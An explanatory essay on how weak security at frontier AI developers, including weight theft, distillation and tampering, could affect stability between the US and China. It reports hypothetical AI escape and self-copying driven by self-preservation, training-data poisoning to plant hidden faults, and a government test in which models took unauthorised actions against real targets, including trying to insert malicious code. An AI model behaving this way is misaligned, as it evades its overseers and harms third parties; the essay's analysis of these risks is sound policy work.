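# How the security of today's AI systems could affect stability between states as they develop more general AI

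## What security and stability mean in the development of general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds capable humans in nearly all cognitive work. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and many governments now regard access to advanced AI as a source of national power. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, cannot yet reliably keep a capable foreign state out of their systems. In December 2026, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relayed a Financial Times report that put both companies at or just below the third of five levels on a security scale from the research organisation RAND. Reuters could not verify the report. If a state can steal or damage a rival's most advanced AI, does developing AGI become more or less dangerous?

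Writers define AGI differently, even within one collection of essays, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The political scientist Sarah Kreps pictures a general engine of prediction and planning, 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Karl Mueller of RAND says AGI must also be able to improve itself, and he does not expect it before the 2030s. Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work, is vaguer still, and the political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define it in advance. These differences have limited effect on the arguments about theft and attack, which require only an AI so powerful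 that a government would fear a rival being the only one to have it.

### What there is to steal or damage

The most discussed asset is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness* that an AGI will also be just a large file on a computer, and that trillions of dollars of American investment would matter little if China could copy that file. This somewhat overstates the case, because a thief still needs computing power to adapt and run the model. Brundage expects computing power to be the main limit on states behind the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that the thief must also be skilled enough to use the model and improve on it.

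Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better models or training them more cheaply. Stealing them helps a rival train its next model and get more from whatever chips it has, whereas stealing weights gives it the current model. Rivals may also discover these secrets independently, without theft, because they concern how the world works. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) give the example of public-key cryptography, which British signals intelligence discovered and kept secret for years before it appeared in the open literature. They expect that a good enough AI could make such rediscoveries more common.

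A rival that obtains a developer's training data, the material from which a model learns, avoids the cost of collecting its own. Attackers can also use training data to compromise a model, because developers use far more of it than people can carefully review. What staff know also matters for security. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, OpenAI employees may work only on projects for which they hold specific clearance. The same article reports that AI professionals in China have been unofficially advised not to travel to the United States, and that staff at the Chinese developer DeepSeek must hand in their passports.

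Research results can also be worth stealing, well before anyone has AGI. The US National Security Agency said in December 2026 that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, though not an immediate and widespread one. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), the agency warned that foreign adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later. A state with such an archive would have a reason to steal the discoveries, since they might help it decrypt the traffic.

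Chips differ from all of these because they come from a short supply chain, which runs through companies such as Nvidia in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, and cannot be copied over a network. But an attacker can destroy them or cut the power to the data centre that houses them. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so the owner may not notice, while deleting the weights achieves little if the owner kept a backup. Theft therefore mostly speeds up the follower and physical sabotage mostly slows the leader, so either one shortens the lead, meaning the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present ability.

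### Three ways security fails

The most familiar security failure is the theft of an asset. Intruders may break in over a network, gain physical access to the machines, or recruit an employee. A milder case is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. This copies some of the other model's abilities without access to its weights, and a rival can do it through the same paid service that ordinary customers use. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count distillation among the less ambitious operations that could still erase a good part of a developer's lead.

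An attacker could also tamper with a model. One with access to the training data might plant examples that teach the model a hidden fault, and one with access to the weights might alter them directly. The victim can then no longer be sure what its model will do, which is serious if a military has begun to take advice from it. Tampering could either increase or reduce stability. Fearon, writing about cyberattacks on military systems generally, observes that a commander who suspects an intrusion cannot tell enemy interference from an ordinary malfunction. He thinks this doubt may mildly favor peace if both sides have it about equally, because it makes starting any complicated operation riskier.

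Finally, a developer's own systems may act outside their permitted bounds, with no thief or spy involved. Brundage describes an AI that breaks out of the network holding it to pursue some goal with less interference. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio considers a superintelligent system whose goals give it a reason to preserve itself, and which copies itself onto poorly protected computers around the world. Such an escape could be a diplomatic problem as well as a safety engineering one, because some of those computers would be in other countries, and a government that finds a foreign company's AI inside its networks has to decide whether somebody sent it.

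### Why states care

Much of the alarm comes from the claim that AGI, or the superintelligence that might follow it, would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate all other actors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, reconstruct the argument for it. AGI would automate most or all labour. Large groups of AGI systems working together would then speed up economic and technical progress, and a big enough lead in wealth and technology would turn into military superiority. Bengio explains why this might happen fast. Training a model takes tens of thousands of chips, and many copies of the finished model can then run at once. If the model were as good at AI research as the best few people in a laboratory, the copies would be equivalent to hundreds of thousands of automated workers, and some experts think superintelligence could follow AGI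 within months or a few years.

Fearon, the most thorough of the doubters, argues that a state with AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival unless it could either destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or stop nearly all of them from arriving. To destroy them, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at about the same time, through thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse, while the defender adds decoys. A missile shield would lead the defender to deliver weapons in other ways, such as smuggling. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and Fearon sees no reason why wealth from AGI should change that.

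Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if, by 2030, AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster. Ten years later, detection methods would be far ahead of anything that today's defence planning allows for, and submarines' value as a deterrent depends on their being hard to find. Fearon replies that states would adapt, and a colleague of his suggests stationing missile submarines in large inland lakes. Fearon accepts that adapting could itself be costly and dangerous. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* raises a second objection, that in a strictly winner-takes-all race a government may regard losing its sovereignty as worse than mutual destruction, in which case the threat of destruction no longer restrains it.

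Fearon has the stronger argument on whether one state could come to dominate all the others, because his opponents mostly assume the military breakthroughs that he asks them to explain. His argument is less reassuring about how governments will behave in the meantime. As Mueller points out, leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so a government that wrongly expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage has the same motive to attack as one that is right.

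Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that no single step in AI capability may be decisive. The advantage may come only from a wide gap, such as that between a state whose AI has reached level 30 on an imagined scale and one whose AI is still at level 15. Such a gap is hard to open while rivals can steal the leader's model weights or sabotage its data centres. If this view is right, how decisive AGI proves to be, and so how much is at stake in the contest to build it, depends partly on how well its owner guards it.

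### Two senses of stability

Strategic stability is a term from nuclear strategy. In the narrow sense, it means that no state sees a gain in striking first. Thomas Schelling, the economist who did much to shape the idea, called a crisis stable when neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. In the wider sense, stability also means that rivals feel little pressure to build up arms. The nuclear analyst James Acton traces both kinds of instability to the fear that the opponent might strike first. This fear can push a government toward launching within minutes or days, and toward enlarging its arsenal over years.

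In the narrow sense, stability in AI development depends on whether a state that expects to fall behind would gain by attacking its rival's project. Strategists call this a preventive attack because it is meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, whereas a pre-emptive attack is meant to strike before a rival's imminent attack. Mueller lists missile strikes, cyberattacks, subtle sabotage and the assassination of researchers among the possible means. The incentive to attack depends heavily on how abruptly the benefits of AI arrive. Pruet and colleagues argue that if the benefits grow gradually, the state that is behind would lose more by attacking than by waiting. If crossing some threshold brings a decisive advantage almost at once, that state may see waiting as worse than going to war.

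The wider sense of stability concerns racing, which means speeding up development, and making it somewhat less safe, mainly to build general AI before a rival does. Even if nobody bombs a data centre, relations between states could still be unstable in this sense if each side cuts its testing short because it believes the other is doing the same.

Nuclear experience suggests that each side should want the other's weapons to be well protected, because a state whose weapons can survive a first strike has no reason to fire in haste. Brundage applies this idea to AI and writes that the United States and China might both benefit if each had robust security against the other. The analogy holds for tampering and for theft by terrorists, which neither government wants. It is weaker for an AGI project as a whole. A missile force can deter an attack without becoming more capable, but a protected AGI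 project keeps improving, which is what the rival fears.

A developer that locks down everything may also remove the signs that could show a nervous government it is not about to lose, a drawback that is easy to miss in the nuclear comparison. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI, when states know little about each other's progress and assume the worst. She would prefer fast development with enough openness, through published evaluations and visible computing capacity, for rivals to keep track. Brundage answers that speed is itself the danger, but losing those signs would be a problem whichever of them is right. Developers can protect a model's weights without hiding what the model can do, but in a race they are likely to do both.

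### From weak security to instability

Weak security could unsettle relations between states by four routes.

- A follower that can copy the leader's models narrows the lead, and with it the time that the leader can afford to spend on making its systems safe.
- Theft changes the prize for winning, because, as the forum post *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues, a winner whose weights are easy to steal will not stay ahead for long.
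- A state that fears defeat may turn to sabotage or to a preventive attack, and exposed networks and data centres make both easier.
- A government may misread an incident, taking a criminal's intrusion or a straying AI system for a deliberate act by its rival, and respond accordingly.

These routes can have opposite effects on stability. Easy theft may push a leader to move faster as its lead shrinks, but it may also persuade a government that an all-out race is not worthwhile. Some people argue that even exposure to sabotage could help, through a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each state holds back because rivals could sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

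No state is known to have stolen or attacked an AGI, so the evidence is indirect. Security assessments estimate how well a developer would withstand an attacker. According to Newmoney's *Financial Times* summary, the level reported for OpenAI and Anthropic measures resilience and does not show that anyone took a model. The record of thefts and incidents covers less capable systems, and only the cases that somebody noticed and disclosed. Strategic argument and formal models can show what would follow from a given set of fears, but not whether governments have them. Laboratory experiments and war games show how real people choose, but with invented stakes. Historical cases, above all the Soviet theft of American atomic secrets, involved real stakes, but nobody could copy the technology as a file. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in national security, and none expressed confidence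 in predicting how AI will change relations between states or in knowing the best course of action.

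## How well AI developers can protect their models today

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, introduced the five-level scale behind the reported ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic. The scale was meant to give developers and policymakers a shared way of describing security. The report concentrates on the theft of weights because a thief who has them doesn't need the chips, data and unpublished methods that went into training. Weights are also easier to guard than most AI secrets. A frontier model fills terabytes, so its owner has some chance of noticing someone copying it, whereas an engineer can memorize a model's design.

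### The RAND scale

The team interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials, information security specialists and 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies. They then collected possible ways to gain access to model weights. They kept a method if it had worked in a real attack on some computer system, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts said it had been used secretly.

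RAND's "Securing AI Model Weights" lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine categories. Many are familiar from ordinary computer crime, such as exploiting software flaws or stealing passwords. Attackers can also work through a supplier, get physical access to the machines, bribe or blackmail an employee, or get an agent hired. Strong defenses against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another, because a thief needs only one route that works.

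The experts next estimated how likely different attackers were to succeed with each route, on a scale from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance) to 5 (more than 80 percent). Getting an agent hired scored 1 for a criminal syndicate, 3 for a standard operation by a state agency and 5 for a state's top-priority operation. Tricking staff into giving up access scored 3 even for amateurs. The experts assumed an average technology company with basic security and counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, so the scores are not the odds of stealing a frontier model.

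Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker, and a developer at that level should also be able to stop all the weaker classes.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Assumed size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
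| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources but valuable access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, with state help such as intercepted communications |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

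The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for relations between states. According to Nevo and colleagues, the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop. A developer at SL3 is therefore vulnerable to a major intelligence agency's routine operations, even if the agency doesn't treat that developer as a national priority.

RAND's 2024 report also lists the minimum protective measures for each level, including two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It defines a system at any of the first four levels as one that can "likely thwart" its class of attacker, but an SL5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most attackers in its class. The team considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time, and thought that some of the missing protections might take about five years to develop.

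### Where the developers stand

The Financial Times got its ratings from two unnamed people in early December 2026. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices, spoke on the record. Gupta quotes her in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* as saying that the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". If she is right, a well-funded criminal gang or a disgruntled researcher might defeat their security, and the companies have no good reason to expect to stop Chinese intelligence.

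Neither company claimed a higher level in the replies that news outlets reported. According to the Greek outlet Newsit, OpenAI said that protecting its models was a core priority and that it had many layers of defence, some of which use AI. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights, but accepted that stopping advanced state attackers would take more investment and cooperation with government. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the labs "could do a lot more and should frankly be required to do a ...".

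Anthropic acknowledged in an August 2026 report on the risks of its models that its protections for model weights were not designed to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that chain together previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, summarises the appendix that contains these statements.

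Anthropic's own standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) records that the company began applying ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The two standards cover much the same outsiders, including criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. ASL-3 also covers state programmes that attack many targets at once with known techniques. But Anthropic promises protection only against basic insider threats, whereas RAND's third class of attacker includes a senior member of the research team who decides to steal. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3, which would fit the reported rating.

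The August report also gives three reasons why weights may become harder to protect.

- Anthropic keeps adding computing capacity from several providers, some with less mature security than others.
- Models improve faster than defences do, so attackers gain better tools before developers are ready for them.
- Developers are closing the easier ways to get at a model's abilities, through stricter checks on customers and measures against distillation, which makes stealing the weights comparatively more attractive.

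The third of these could undermine policies that treat each leak separately. If a government persuades developers to block distillation but not to strengthen their defences against intrusion, a rival may switch from copying a model's outputs to stealing the model itself.

The ratings have changed little over the years, as far as they can be compared. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that leading American labs treated security as an afterthought. An earlier forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most labs at level 2 or 3, and the Financial Times gave OpenAI and Anthropic similar ratings. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argued that developers might fail to catch up because secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months.

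The companies did add protections in the meantime. The Decoder reported that by 2025 OpenAI kept internal systems offline unless staff had explicit approval to connect them, had introduced biometric access controls, and had hired security experts with military backgrounds. A developer can improve a good deal while staying at the same security level, because each level covers a wide range of attackers. But the models became far more capable over the same period, so a thief who gets past roughly the same level of defence now gains much more.

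All of these ratings concern weights. Algorithmic secrets are harder to guard because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND approach to these secrets and identifies 44 routes of attack. A brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to give a method away. The main defence is to divide the research so that few people know a complete method, but this slows the work because researchers learn from one another. The paper says that most frontier developers might already be taking the measures that the lower levels require, but it does not rate any company.

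### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can read which attackers a company claims to stop and which it does not. Anthropic has also published a list of ten controls, which include requiring two people to approve any access to weights, banning unapproved software, and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are large, the limit on data transfer would make stealing them take longer and give the company more chances to catch the thief. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly over this limit. Some thought it would be extremely useful and disrupt little work, while others thought it would be ineffective and harm legitimate use.

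It is much harder to find out whether the controls work. According to the commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls and did not say which six. The obvious reason is that a public list of weaknesses would help attackers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out the company's own safety rules, has sections on redactions and external review. A reviewer with enough access could examine what the public cannot see, but everyone else would still have to trust the reviewer.

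Outsiders may not know how many valuable models a company holds. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and tests exploratory models it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A foreign intelligence service might want one of these models more than any the company sells.

Disputes about an AI developer's security are hard to settle from outside, as the forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* shows. Anthropic's standard promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams. The post points out that this must include any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and expresses doubt that Anthropic could resist them. The objection has some force because these companies also supply Anthropic with computing power, so some of their staff may be able to reach the machines that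 run its models. To answer it, Anthropic would have to disclose how it protects weights on other companies' hardware, which a thief would also want to know.

The reported ratings also cover only two American companies, but stability between the United States and China depends on how well Chinese developers protect their models too. Nevo and colleagues mostly assume that the thief is foreign, but they warn that a developer will find its weights much harder to protect if its own country's intelligence services are willing to act against companies at home.

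### AI for attackers and defenders

AI can find flaws in software, which helps attackers break in and helps defenders fix the flaws. The effect on security depends partly on who finds a flaw first and how quickly defenders can install the fix everywhere. Defenders are often slow, and RAND's experts estimated that even amateurs had a 40 to 60 percent chance of success against software whose owner had not installed an existing fix.

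A frontier developer has some advantages over attackers, since it can examine its own code and use a new model before anyone else. According to the blogger's commentary, Anthropic tried to share some of this head start. After tests showed that its Mythos 5 model was much better at hacking than its predecessors, the company withheld it from the general public but gave selected partners access so that they could secure critical software. The commentary also says, without giving evidence, that GLM 5.3 is equally capable. Anyone can download GLM 5.3, so if the claim is true, the head start was short.

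Defenders who lack money and staff may gain less from AI. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a strategy paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends public funding for especially vulnerable groups, including small businesses and the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software. The security of open-source software also affects frontier developers, because they build it into their own systems, and RAND's inventory includes it among the routes of attack.

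Attackers are already using AI. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) describes hacking operations that used its Claude models and that the company disrupted over the previous six months. Some of the hackers belonged to groups that Anthropic suspects of working for states. The company says that AI has moved from assisting in such operations to orchestrating them. Its evidence is limited to the users it caught on its own service.

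In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times across several models, with their usual safeguards off and access to the internet. In ten of the runs, about 8 percent, a model took unauthorised action against real targets. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, but it had picked the wrong project. This is evidence that models can attempt a technique in RAND's inventory without a person directing each step, but it is weak evidence about frontier developers' security because none of their guarded systems was the target.

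Tests on simulated networks have a similar weakness. The designers make sure that at least one way in exists, and often nobody is watching for intruders, so a clumsy attempt has no consequences. A model that takes over such a network can find and link flaws, but it has not had to avoid a security team, get two people to approve its access or move terabytes out through a restricted connection. However, a test of a model working alone may understate the danger, since a state would combine the model with human specialists and perhaps an employee inside the company.

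AI can also reduce the protection that each RAND level provides. Nevo and colleagues defined attackers by the people, time and money they could put into an operation, and estimated what they could do in 2024. If AI lets ten people do work that once took a hundred, a criminal gang can mount something close to a state operation. A developer could then keep every protection that earned it a rating of SL3 and still be less secure than before. However, AI will help with some attacks much more than others. It can speed up the search for flaws more than it can help someone carry a device into a guarded building.

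### How much weight the ratings can bear

Security levels are a matter of expert judgement, and the experts disagree most about the strongest attackers. Some experts RAND interviewed believed that the protections listed for SL3 would stop everyone, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the scores for each route of attack are not true averages. The number of routes open only to states is also uncertain. It is about a dozen in the RAND report's summary, eight in a later chapter, and nine when counted from the table of scores. This method is probably too imprecise to distinguish "at SL3" from "just below SL3".

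Nevo and colleagues also excluded sabotage from the scale, meaning attacks that corrupt a model or disable it, including by poisoning its training data. Better protection of weights would make some of these attacks harder too, since a thief and a saboteur may need access to the same machines. But a developer that reached SL5 could still lose a data centre to a missile or a power cut.

A security level also does not give the probability that a state will steal a model. That depends on how many states try, how often they try and what else they could do with the same people. As an illustration, if each attempt independently had a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A developer that stops nine in ten attempts would therefore probably lose its model to a persistent attacker. A poorly defended developer would still keep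 its model if no state tried to steal it. States may hold back because they fear exposure, or because they can get similar abilities more cheaply by distillation or from models that anyone can download.

A count of known thefts cannot show how well AI developers protect their models, because the most capable attackers are also the hardest to detect. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. Such intruders often stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. Much less skilled people can also go unnoticed for a while. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors at outside companies had gained unapproved access to some of its models, though not to the weights. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the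 access had been open for several weeks and that the company found out from an outside tip.

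## What has been stolen or copied so far

Most known losses at American AI developers do not involve model weights. A Google engineer took designs for the company's AI data centres, and US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models by distillation. Weights, designs and copied abilities differ in their value to a rival and in the quality of the evidence for their loss.

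### Stolen weights

OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of distillation by Chinese companies, but only a few thefts of weights are publicly known, according to Alper's Reuters article *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to the companies' model weights, and how they were protecting those weights. Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately replied to Reuters.

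Khanna warned that stealing one advanced model could erase the American lead over China with a single click, although China would still be short of chips to run it.

He was right to ask about failed attempts as well as successful ones, because a lack of successful attempts is evidence of good security only if the company has repelled serious ones. Even complete answers would leave out intrusions that nobody noticed. A state that stole a model could run it in secret, for hacking or its own research, and never release anything that might reveal the theft. A company that distils a model to improve a commercial product, however, has to sell the result, which lets rivals examine it.

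### The Ding case

The best-documented theft was by one employee, Linwei Ding, who joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helps the chips in its data centres run AI efficiently. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. He copied the text into a note-taking app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

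The trade secrets in these files concerned the supercomputers on which Google trains and runs large models. They covered the design of Google's own AI chips (TPUs), the software that joins thousands of chips into one machine, and a custom network card. None were model weights. A Chinese company would struggle to make the chips from these designs because the US and Dutch governments block sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China, as the careers charity 80,000 Hours explains.

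Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed Ding about a job as its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month. In 2023 Ding founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. One of its documents referred to his experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company. He also applied to a Chinese government programme that rewards people for bringing research home from abroad.

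Google had many of the expected controls. It logged file transfers, restricted network access for employees travelling in China, and compared where employees logged in with where their badges opened doors. Ding got a colleague to scan his badge while he was away. In December 2023 Google noticed him uploading more files from China, but he told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It searched his network history only then, and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. Ding had already resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing. The FBI searched his home the day before the flight.

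In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official, in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. Economic espionage, unlike theft of trade secrets, requires a link to a foreign state, as The Next Web explained in *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, and Chhabria found too little evidence of one. He saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give officials any secrets. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*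 (2026), Chhabria thought the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding intended "to make money off the Chinese government". The Justice Department has appealed.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison for the thefts. The standard range was zero to six months, but the judge considered that too low for such a systematic and brazen theft, NDTV Profit reported in *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*.

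The case is strong evidence that one insider can steal valuable engineering secrets for a year without his employer stopping him. It does little to show that the Chinese state was behind the theft. Prosecutors did not have to show that the files had helped anyone in China train a better model, so the convictions do not establish how much the theft narrowed the American lead.

### How distillation works

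Developers often distill their own models to make a small, cheap model that behaves like a large one. The same method works on a competitor's model and has four steps.

1. The copier writes a large number of prompts that call for the skills it wants, such as programming problems or legal questions.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers together with any reasoning the teacher shows.
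3. It throws out bad answers, for example computer programs that fail when it runs them.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the answers that remain.

The last step works much like ordinary training. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. In distillation, the student sees a prompt x and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and has to predict the token that the teacher wrote next. Its error over an answer of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, is

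L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T and p is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's actual token. With natural logarithms, a token to which the student gave a probability of 90 percent adds about 0.1 to the error, and one to which it gave 1 percent adds about 4.6. Training changes the student's weights to make this error smaller, over millions of answers. The student thus learns from worked solutions to exactly the problems its developer cares about, which would be slow and expensive to collect from people.

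Distillation still gives a copier less than stealing the weights would. The student model learns from the teacher's responses to the copier's prompts, and may miss abilities that those prompts didn't require. The copier usually sees only the output text, without the probabilities behind it, and often only a summary of the reasoning. It also needs a decent model of its own to start from, and the chips and engineers to train it. Someone with stolen weights gets all the model's abilities at once, can run it without an account that the developer might close, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

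Distilling a model also requires some way to put questions to it. If a developer kept its first AGI inside the company, outsiders could not distil it, although they could still try to steal its weights. Distillation is therefore most useful for following a leader that sells access to its best models. A company can also distil a model and then train its copy further on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and the copy may overtake the original at those tasks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that Chinese companies can never get ahead because they distil American models would therefore be true only of companies that did nothing else.

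### The American accusations

On 8 September 2026 the US government made its most detailed accusation of distillation so far. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency), named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that since at least late 2024 these companies had extracted billions of tokens, over millions of exchanges, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

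American developers do not offer these models in China, so the companies allegedly disguised their requests. They sent them through grey-market intermediaries, known as transfer stations, which hide where requests come from. They spread the traffic over several providers and switched automatically when one route was blocked. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

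The agencies list the models each company targeted and, in most cases, the skills it wanted. They say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek got by distillation.

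The passages about the individual companies make specific claims but don't reproduce the account records or messages the agencies relied on. Publishing those records might show the companies how to avoid detection, but without them outsiders have to take the agencies' word. Some of the dates are also hard to reconcile. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in early 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August of that year, followed by Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the period they give ends too early. The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. These problems are a reason not to rely on every detail, though they don't refute the central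 claim.

The claim about the Chinese state is much weaker than the claim about the companies. The agencies wrote that the distillation took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". A government can know what its companies are doing without having ordered it, paid for it or received the results. As in the Ding case, the evidence that technology was taken is stronger than the evidence that the Chinese government directed or supported it.

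DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to the Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. It said that the accusation had no basis in evidence or law and that companies everywhere use distillation, according to the National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry accused Washington of double standards, since American developers have disclosed that they distil Chinese models. It also objected that the United States was using its security agencies to protect private commercial interests.

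The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the agencies themselves call it a legitimate and useful technique. The agencies object that the companies allegedly got around geographic restrictions and broke the American developers' terms of use. The double-standards argument does not really answer this objection, because many Chinese developers let anyone download their best models, so an American company can use them without disguising itself. The point about commercial interests is more awkward for Washington, because Anthropic and OpenAI, which have made similar accusations, compete with cheap Chinese models. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, is among those who say Anthropic is lobbying to hamstring its Chinese competitors. Anthropic's chief executive denies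 this.

### How much copying explains

According to 80,000 Hours, the best Chinese models in 2026 scored about as well across dozens of tests as American models had six and a half months earlier. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and researchers estimate that this difference alone should put China about 13 months behind. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that distillation closes roughly half of the gap, which 80,000 Hours compares to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

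These figures fit together almost too well. An American advantage of sixteen times the computing power is four doublings. If that gives a lag of 13 months, and each doubling adds the same amount, then each adds 3.25 months. Four times as many chips would reduce China's disadvantage by two doublings and shorten its lag to six and a half months, which is the measured figure. Distillation would then explain the whole difference, with no part left for the skill of Chinese researchers to explain.

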